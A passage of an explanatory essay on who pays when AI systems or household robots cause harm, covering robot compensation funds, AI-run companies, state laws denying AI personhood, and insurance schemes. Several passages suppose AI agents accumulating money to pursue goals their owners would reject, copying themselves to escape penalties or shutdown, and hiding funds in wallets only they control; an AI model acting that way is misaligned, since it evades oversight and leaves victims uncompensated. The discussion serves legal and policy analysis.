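The third scheme seems sufficient for a household robot. The visitor needs to know who owns the robot and who made it, and could find out from a number plate.

### A €20,000 fund and a €90,000 claim

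Suppose the household robot is an electronic person with a fund of €20,000. The fund's value to the visitor depends on who else is liable and whether the visitor may still sue them.

| Who else is liable | No fund | The fund, plus claims against others | The fund instead of claims against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solvent manufacturer | €90,000 | €90,000 | €20,000 |
| A careless owner who can pay only €30,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 |
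| Nobody, or only a bankrupt company | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

If the fund replaces other claims, the visitor receives €70,000 less whenever the manufacturer is liable and solvent. If the visitor can still claim against others, the fund never leaves them worse off and sometimes helps them. But in the first row it only changes who pays. An owner who had put in the whole €20,000 would be paying part of the manufacturer's debt, unless the fund could recover the money from the manufacturer.

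The fund also has to pay for any other harm the robot does. If the neighbour claims €4,000 at the same time and the two share the fund in proportion to their claims, the visitor gets about €19,149 and the neighbour €851. If the neighbour claims first and is paid in full, only €16,000 remains for the visitor. Either way, the next victim gets nothing until somebody refills the fund, so a sensible law would require the robot to stay switched off until then.

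Holding a separate fund for each robot is also wasteful. Giving 50,000 robots €20,000 each would tie up €1 billion. If five people a year suffered injuries costing €90,000 each, the funds would pay only €100,000 of the €450,000 in losses, because each victim could claim from only one fund. A single pool would cover all five victims in full if owners paid €9 a year for each robot.

### Whether the device would shield its makers

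Chesterman warns that the maker of a self-driving car with legal personality could tell victims to collect their damages from the car. If the car owned nothing, the victims would win their case but receive no money. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had raised this objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They argued that people would use artificial persons to escape liability, and that the difficulty of holding such persons to account outweighed any moral reason for creating them.

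Even governments have benefited from such a shield. More than 20 of them belonged to the International Tin Council, which bought tin to support its price. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the governments, but the House of Lords held that the governments did not have to pay, because the Council was a separate legal person.

Supporters can reply that making a device liable protects its manufacturer only if the law also releases the manufacturer from liability. A statute could make the device liable and leave the manufacturer's liability unchanged. This answers the objection, but it also removes much of the reason for making the device liable, since the fund then adds nothing whenever the manufacturer can pay.

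By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a proposed law for US states, would deny legal personhood to frontier models and treat them as products. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Defendants couldn't escape liability by saying that the model "acted on its own". Developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly and severally liable, and a developer couldn't pass its liability to another business by contract. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would help the visitor only if the robot ran on one of them.

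The 2018 open letter objected, as Chesterman does, that a robot lacks the people who direct a company. A-corps partly meet this objection by requiring human owners. The letter also argued that supporters of electronic persons overestimated what robots could do, an argument that has become weaker as AI agents have improved. It added that supporters were wrong to think liability would be impossible to prove. That still applies to the household robot, because a court can presume a defect without knowing exactly why the robot turned.

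### Whether losing money would make anyone careful

A capped fund gives the manufacturer less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the manufacturer only has to refill the robot's fund after each accident. With one serious injury a year for every 10,000 robots, it then pays €2 a year per robot instead of €9. The stair sensor described earlier costs €6 a year. If the sensor prevented every injury, it would avert €9 of harm but save the manufacturer only €2, so the manufacturer would have no financial reason to fit it.

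An AI that manages its own money raises a similar problem. Suppose an A-corp with €20,000 can make a deal that has an even chance of earning it €30,000 or costing a stranger €90,000. On average the deal does €30,000 more harm than good. But the A-corp can't lose more than its €20,000, so on average it gains €5,000 and will probably go ahead.

The example is consistent with the claim that AIs respond to losing resources, but the A-corp responds only to losses it would bear itself. Arbel and colleagues could reply that a successful A-corp also has a reputation and future profits to protect. That should make an established business more careful, but a new A-corp, or one about to finish its only task, has much less to lose. A higher minimum fund would also help, though putting €90,000 behind each of 50,000 household robots would tie up €4.5 billion.

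The household robot may not respond at all to losing the money in its fund. It needs electricity and a working motor to carry laundry, and it can do so equally well with an empty fund. The loss would matter to its task only if the law then required someone to switch the robot off and the robot could take that into account.

Letting AIs accumulate money also creates a danger, because an AI might behave well until it had enough to pursue goals its owner would never have accepted. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would look for resources anyway, and that the authorities can watch, tax or confiscate money in a registered company more easily than money an AI has hidden. They add that AIs with a legal way to prosper have less reason to break the rules, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that did. This reply is reasonable if AIs can already gain access to money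 unlawfully, but if they mostly can't, A-corps would give them money they would otherwise lack.

### Copying, deletion and stolen keys

A-corps deal fairly well with agents that might escape a penalty by copying themselves. The company owes the debt, and still owes it after every AI that worked for it has gone. A copy that left the A-corp would have no certificate, so an honest seller of computing power would have good reason to refuse to sell to it.

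Owners could set up a new A-corp for each risky job and let it fail, much as the New York taxi owner divided his cabs among ten companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, and point out that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T, which benefits from a single well-known name, is a poor comparison for an owner who plans to leave victims unpaid and so benefits from having many. They also want judges to readily make owners pay in such cases, which would help more than the registration fee.

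Theft of the A-corp's key is a harder problem. Anything signed with the key counts as the A-corp's act, so a thief can make it liable for a fraud. The neighbour would do better under this rule than under the ordinary law described earlier, because it wouldn't matter whether a hacker or the robot had invented the drain. The money would come out of the owner's investment, even if the owner had been careful.

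### Whether insurance would do the same job

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the Commission's expert group, illustrates this objection with a self-driving car that is liable for its own accidents. Victims would receive money only if someone insured the car or gave it assets. If that money was less than they could recover under existing law, they would try to sue the people behind the car, and if it was enough, making the car a legal person would be a formality. The group concluded that harm done by even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that people or existing legal persons are responsible for, and that any remaining gaps called for new laws directed at those persons.

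Arbel and colleagues would reply that insuring a human gives the AI itself no reason to behave differently. For the household robot, the expert group still has the better argument. The robot already has an owner and a manufacturer, either of whom could buy insurance, and nobody has shown that the robot would be more careful if it had its own money.

A separate legal entity is more useful for an agent that makes hundreds of deals a month. Its owner could give it €20,000 to trade with while protecting the rest of their savings, and anyone dealing with it could find out how much it had. But an ordinary company can also hold €20,000, and its directors can let an AI agent manage the account. Chesterman similarly thinks lawmakers could use corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, as long as any limit on liability is open and subject to the usual rules. He also describes letting AI systems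 act for humans in certain fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name.

### What the law says in December 2026

No country appears to let an AI system own property or be sued in its own name. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* found in 2025 that AI systems were legal objects everywhere the law had dealt with the question. Novelli and colleagues write that EU rules tend to resist AI personhood and that courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and Tokyo made a chatbot an online "resident", but Chesterman regards both as publicity stunts.

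In England, AI systems can't be sued, as both the Law Commission and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce have confirmed. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission considered whether Parliament should give AI systems some form of legal personality. It thought current systems were probably not advanced enough to justify this, but that AI was progressing rapidly enough to make the question worth discussing. It also warned that developers might use AI systems to shield themselves from liability.

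Some American lawyers think software can already run a legal person. Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Many state laws would dissolve a company with no members, so it is unclear how long this arrangement could last. Wyoming and Tennessee also have laws that allow members of a decentralised autonomous organisation to let software manage some or all of it. In either case, the victim would sue the organisation, not the software.

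Other American laws rule out AI personhood in advance. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's to land, plants and the weather, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* explains.

Tennessee has probably joined them. Its Senate passed a similar bill 26 to 6 in April 2026 and its House passed it 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) later reported that the governor had signed it. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in late June, but a Tennessee bill becomes law without a signature unless the governor vetoes it in time.

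In March, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill to deny AI personhood. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". At the end of June, similar bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

These laws change little for the visitor, who couldn't have sued the robot anyway. Their effect on A-corps would depend on the wording. An A-corp is a company with human owners, so a law that only denies personhood to AI systems might still allow one. Ohio's bill would go further and bar AI systems from being managers or owning property, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and close the question permanently. They may well be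 premature, but they aren't permanent, because a later legislature can repeal them, just as it could repeal a law creating electronic persons.

### When nobody owns the system

The case for making a system liable is strongest when every other possible debtor has disappeared. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that supports itself and has outlived its owner. Such an agent might be built from free software that volunteers wrote, and might cause a stranger a loss of €90,000 in 2039.

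The agent may have an owner after all, because a dead person's property normally passes to their heirs or, if there are none, to the state. But the heirs may not know they own an AI agent, and under English law an owner who has done nothing wrong often owes nothing. The volunteers are probably exempt from product liability. If a company had sold the agent in 2027, the ten-year period for claims would be over, and the EU directive wouldn't cover a purely financial loss anyway. The company that rents out the servers can switch the agent off once it learns of the problem, but it probably isn't liable for what happened before then.

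If the agent holds €20,000 and a court can freeze the account, the stranger recovers €20,000. As with the casks of wine, this doesn't require the agent to be a legal person.

Making the agent a debtor could give the stranger a claim on its later earnings. If it makes €500 a month after paying for its servers, it could pay the remaining €70,000 in nearly 12 years. But someone would have to keep running a system that had already cost the stranger €90,000. If it was likely to cause similar harm again, it would be better to switch it off, even though this would end the payments. If it was safe enough to keep running, a court could appoint a person to supervise it and collect its earnings. The stranger would be paid in much the same way, and that person could also switch the agent off.

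Preventing systems from losing their owners would be better still. An A-corp's register could require each owner to name a successor, and suspend the A-corp's certificates if the owner died and nobody took over. Banks and sellers of computing power would then stop dealing with it before it did any harm.

This wouldn't stop an agent that had never registered. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. An agent that copied itself this way might spread across computers without their owners knowing, and keep its money in a digital wallet that only it could open. A judgment against it would be worthless unless the authorities could find the copies or an exchange froze the money when the agent tried to spend it.

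## Insurance and compensation funds

Naibel Benavides Leon died in April 2019, and more than seven years later Tesla is still appealing against the award to her estate. The visitor could face a similar wait, because the owner, the manufacturer and the firmware updater can each argue that one of the others should pay. Legislators can avoid much of this delay by requiring an insurer or a fund to pay the victim before fault is decided.

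### The UK's scheme for self-driving vehicles

Ordinary motor insurance covers a driver's liability, which doesn't help a pedestrian much if software was driving and nobody was careless. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with this by making the vehicle's insurer directly liable. A claim works as follows:

1. The victim shows that a self-driving vehicle on the government's list at least partly caused the accident while driving itself in a public place in Great Britain. A vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.
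2. The insurer pays for death, injury and most damage to other people's property. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness.
3. If the victim was partly at fault, the insurer pays less.
4. Once the insurer and the victim have settled the amount, or a court has, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer instead. The insurer can then pursue the carmaker, a software firm or another driver.

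The third step was difficult because English courts reduce damages by comparing the victim's fault with the defendant's, but the insurer has done nothing wrong and a car can't be at fault. Under the Act, courts therefore treat the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault.

People inside the car can claim too. The main exception is the person in charge, who cannot claim if the accident happened solely because they negligently let the car start driving itself, for example by switching on a motorway system in a snowy lane.

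In the fourth step, the insurer has no better claim against the carmaker than the victim had. To recover its money, it has to prove a defect or negligence, and if it can't, it bears the loss. Proof is still difficult, but it is now up to the insurer, which can afford to hire an engineer.

A policy may exclude or limit cover if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibits, or from a failure to install an update that the insured person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. These exclusions apply only to injuries to people the policy insures. Suppose an owner ignores an urgent brake update for two months, and the car then injures both the owner and a cyclist. The insurer may owe the owner nothing, but it must still pay the cyclist, and can then recover that money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

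If the robot's owner ignored a patch, the manufacturer might escape liability, and the owner might not have €90,000 to pay the visitor. Under the 2018 Act's approach, the insurer rather than the visitor would bear the risk that the owner can't pay.

### Whether anyone has used the scheme

The scheme took effect in Great Britain on 21 April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp. However, the government's list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty in May 2026, so the scheme did not then apply to any vehicles.

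The Wayve cars in London don't change this, because a driver has to monitor them, which means they are not "driving themselves". According to Mondaq, vehicles in the government's pilot scheme, which allows journeys without a safety driver, must first go on the list, and anyone they harm could then claim under the Act. But Popa reported in September that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit for driverless passenger services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no such service had yet started in Europe. So it seems that no insurer has paid a claim under the Act.

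According to HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026), authorisation under the 2024 Act will eventually replace the list, but insurers will remain directly liable. A car could also come under the scheme if its manufacturer added self-driving through a software update. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers who plan this to explain how they will tell owners to inform their insurers.

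Most American states still expect crash victims to claim against a negligent driver, an approach that Covington (2023) considers an awkward fit for fully self-driving cars. Research for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) shows that some states require autonomous vehicles to carry liability insurance. Such insurance makes it more likely that a liable company can pay, but the victim must still prove liability.

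### New Zealand's accident scheme

Since 1974, a public body in New Zealand, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has covered almost everyone in the country for injuries from accidents, whoever caused them. It covers a collision with a robot just as it covers a car crash or a fall from a ladder.

If the visitor lived and worked in New Zealand, the corporation would contribute to the cost of treatment and, after the first week, pay 80% of lost earnings up to a ceiling. It would also pay a lump sum for serious permanent impairment, but nothing separately for pain. So the visitor would probably receive less than €90,000. If €50,000 of the loss was earnings, for example, the visitor would bear at least €10,000 of it. But the visitor would need a doctor's certificate rather than the robot's firmware records, and payments could begin within weeks.

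In exchange, people with covered injuries can't sue for compensation. They can still seek punitive damages, but not for ordinary carelessness. Taxes and levies on wages, employers and vehicles fund the scheme. Employees' own wage levies pay for most of their accidents outside work, so the robot's manufacturer would contribute little or nothing to the cost of the visitor's fall.

The scheme doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the neighbour would still have to recover the €4,000 in some other way.

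### Funds of last resort in the European Union

The Product Liability Directive doesn't create a compensation fund, but Article 8(5) permits national ones. Governments may use existing schemes for particular sectors, or set up new ones, to pay victims of defective products who go uncompensated because nobody is liable under the directive or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union preferred schemes that don't use public revenue, but a recital leaves that decision to each country.

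Because Article 8(5) says "may", it gives the visitor nothing if their country has no such scheme. It also concerns *defective* products, so it doesn't obviously help someone hurt by a robot that was as safe as people could expect. Governments can cover those victims too, because the directive doesn't affect insurance and social security schemes. According to a recital, some countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

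Every EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau does this with money from a levy on insurers. A similar levy on robot makers could fund compensation for an injured visitor when the only party liable is a bankrupt manufacturer, without affecting claims against solvent manufacturers.

### What insurers now exclude

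All of these schemes except the public ones depend on insurers being willing to sell coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to *commercial general liability* policies. These policies protect businesses against claims for injury and property damage.

The product liability exclusion matters most to a robot maker. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system trained on data and able to create "content or responses". A household robot that talks through a language model fits this definition. If the same model decides how the robot moves, the visitor's fall arguably arose out of generative AI. The manufacturer has a good argument that the fall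 did not if a separate program controls the wheels, unless a court decides that turning towards a person on a landing is a "response".

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) points out that attaching one of these forms generally reduces cover, because the older wording didn't exclude such claims. The manufacturer still owes the visitor the same amount, but with less cover a small manufacturer may be unable to pay.

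Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the new forms. Even Joe Lam, who helped write them, didn't know, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), which reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reported that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked their cover.

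The insurer Berkley has a much broader AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. Its definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day (2026), includes any system that infers from its input how to make decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". That would include almost any robot, but these policies mostly concern financial claims, so the exclusion matters more to a firm whose shopping agent invents discounts than to one whose robot injures someone.

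Lam defends exclusions on the ground that some insurers would otherwise refuse to cover a business at all. An insurer might be nervous about the household robots because identical robots can all go wrong on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen independently of each other. If one bad update raised the number of serious injuries from the usual five a year to 40, it would cost €3.6 million, as much as eight normal years.

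Still, excluding a technology is a crude way to limit that danger. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). As more ordinary products contain AI, such a clause could remove cover for falls and fires that insurers have always paid for. A cap on the total payable for any one update would limit the danger more directly.

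### Specialist cover

AI insurance may develop as insurance against hacking did. According to the law firm Fenwick, older policies covered hacking "silently", because nobody had thought to exclude it. Insurers then added exclusions and later sold separate policies. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that many policies are still silent about AI, and that a think tank expects disputes about what they cover.

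Some specialist cover is already on sale. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. In November 2026 the robotaxi company WeRide announced an insurance programme whose first partners are Allianz in Singapore and China's Ping An (Leggett, 2026, *WeRide unveils insurance partnership for autonomous vehicles*). The American insurer Lemonade promises to halve its rates for miles that a Tesla drives with Full Self-Driving on, according to The Zebra's *Insuring the In-Between*.

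These products mostly cover businesses and cars, where an insurer can collect a lot of data or charge a substantial premium. A private owner of a household robot is more likely to rely on home insurance.

### What home insurance covers

Home insurance policies seldom mention robots. British policies commonly cover the household's legal liability for accidental injury and property damage, so if a robot injured a visitor after the owner had ignored its lurching, the insurer would probably pay the visitor. If the owner had been careful, the insurer would defend the owner, and the visitor would get nothing. The same kind of policy is more useful to the visitor in France, where the owner can be liable without fault.

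Many policies exclude motorised vehicles but make exceptions for such things as lawnmowers and wheelchairs. A robot that rolls on its own motor does not clearly fall under either the exclusion or the exceptions. The standard American homeowner's form is more helpful because it still covers unregistered vehicles used only to service a residence.

American home policies also usually pay a guest's medical bills regardless of fault, but often only up to $1,000 or $5,000. That would cover only a small part of the visitor's loss.

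The neighbour's €4,000 generally falls outside these policies, because being talked out of money is neither an injury nor damage to property.

### Whether pooled payment makes people careless

Someone who won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Drivers also have their own safety to think about, but a robot's manufacturer isn't at risk of injury, so having to pay may matter more to it.

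How much carelessness a pool encourages depends on how it charges its members. Suppose two manufacturers each have 50,000 robots in use, and each robot causes an average of €9 of injury a year. One manufacturer is considering the stair sensor, which costs €6 per robot a year, and expects it to prevent 80% of the harm.

| Yearly cost per robot | Neither fits the sensor | One fits it: that manufacturer | One fits it: its competitor |
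|---|---|---|---|
| A fund that charges every robot the same | €9.00 | €11.40 | €5.40 |
| Premiums that match each model's record | €9.00 | €7.80 | €9.00 |

The sensor prevents €7.20 of harm for €6, so it is worth fitting. With a flat levy, the manufacturer that fits it pays the whole €6 but gets only half the benefit (€3.60), and its competitor gets the other half. With separate premiums, the manufacturer that fits the sensor saves a net €1.20 per robot. New Zealand adjusts some employers' levies according to their claims for the same reason.

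Premiums are slow to reflect how safe a model is, though. Five injuries a year are too few to show whether a model is safe or has had few accidents by chance, and an update can make the old figures irrelevant. Recourse depends on the particular accident. If the insurer can recover €90,000 by proving that an update was defective, it has good reason to look for the defect, and the manufacturer has good reason to test the next update. Recourse also costs money, since the two companies may spend years arguing about the cause after the victim has been compensated. Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026) predicts that AI will make product claims more complex and costly, and advises manufacturers to look carefully at recovery clauses in their contracts with suppliers.

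Neither premiums nor recourse guarantees the visitor an explanation. The insurer and the manufacturer may settle privately, and the visitor, who has already been paid, has no lawsuit in which to demand the records. A scheme could fix this by requiring insurers to give victims any technical report, or by having an independent body investigate serious accidents, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for some car crashes.

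### Where the visitor's €90,000 would end up

If a country applied the 2018 Act's approach to household robots and made every owner buy insurance, the visitor would show that the robot caused the fall, and the owner's insurer would pay €90,000. The table shows who would ultimately bear that cost, assuming that the Product Liability Directive applies and that the owner is liable only for carelessness.

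| What the insurer discovers | Who repays the insurer | Who finally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sent a defective update | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or its own insurer if the policy has no AI exclusion |
| The manufacturer was 50% responsible, the software firm 30% and the owner 20% | The two companies | The manufacturer €45,000, the software firm €27,000 and the owner's insurer €18,000 |
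| The owner ignored a safety-critical update, and the manufacturer is not liable | The owner, as far as the policy allows | The owner, and the insurer for anything it can't recover |
| The defect was undiscoverable and the owner was careful | Nobody | The insurer |
| The manufacturer is liable but bankrupt, and the owner was careful | Nobody, apart from any share of the bankrupt company's assets | The insurer |

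In the second row, the insurer still bears the owner's 20% because the owner bought insurance against ordinary carelessness. When the insurer bears the whole €90,000, it passes the cost on through premiums, adding €1.80 per robot if it covered all 50,000. Manufacturers also pass on what they pay by charging more for robots, so in most cases robot buyers share the cost of the injuries robots cause.

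Some owners wouldn't buy the insurance, and the police couldn't check for it by number plate because robots don't have them. The scheme would need either a guarantee fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau or a rule that manufacturers must insure every robot before selling it. Requiring manufacturers to insure would be simpler, since one company would buy one policy for 50,000 robots, but the cover would need to continue if that company went bankrupt.
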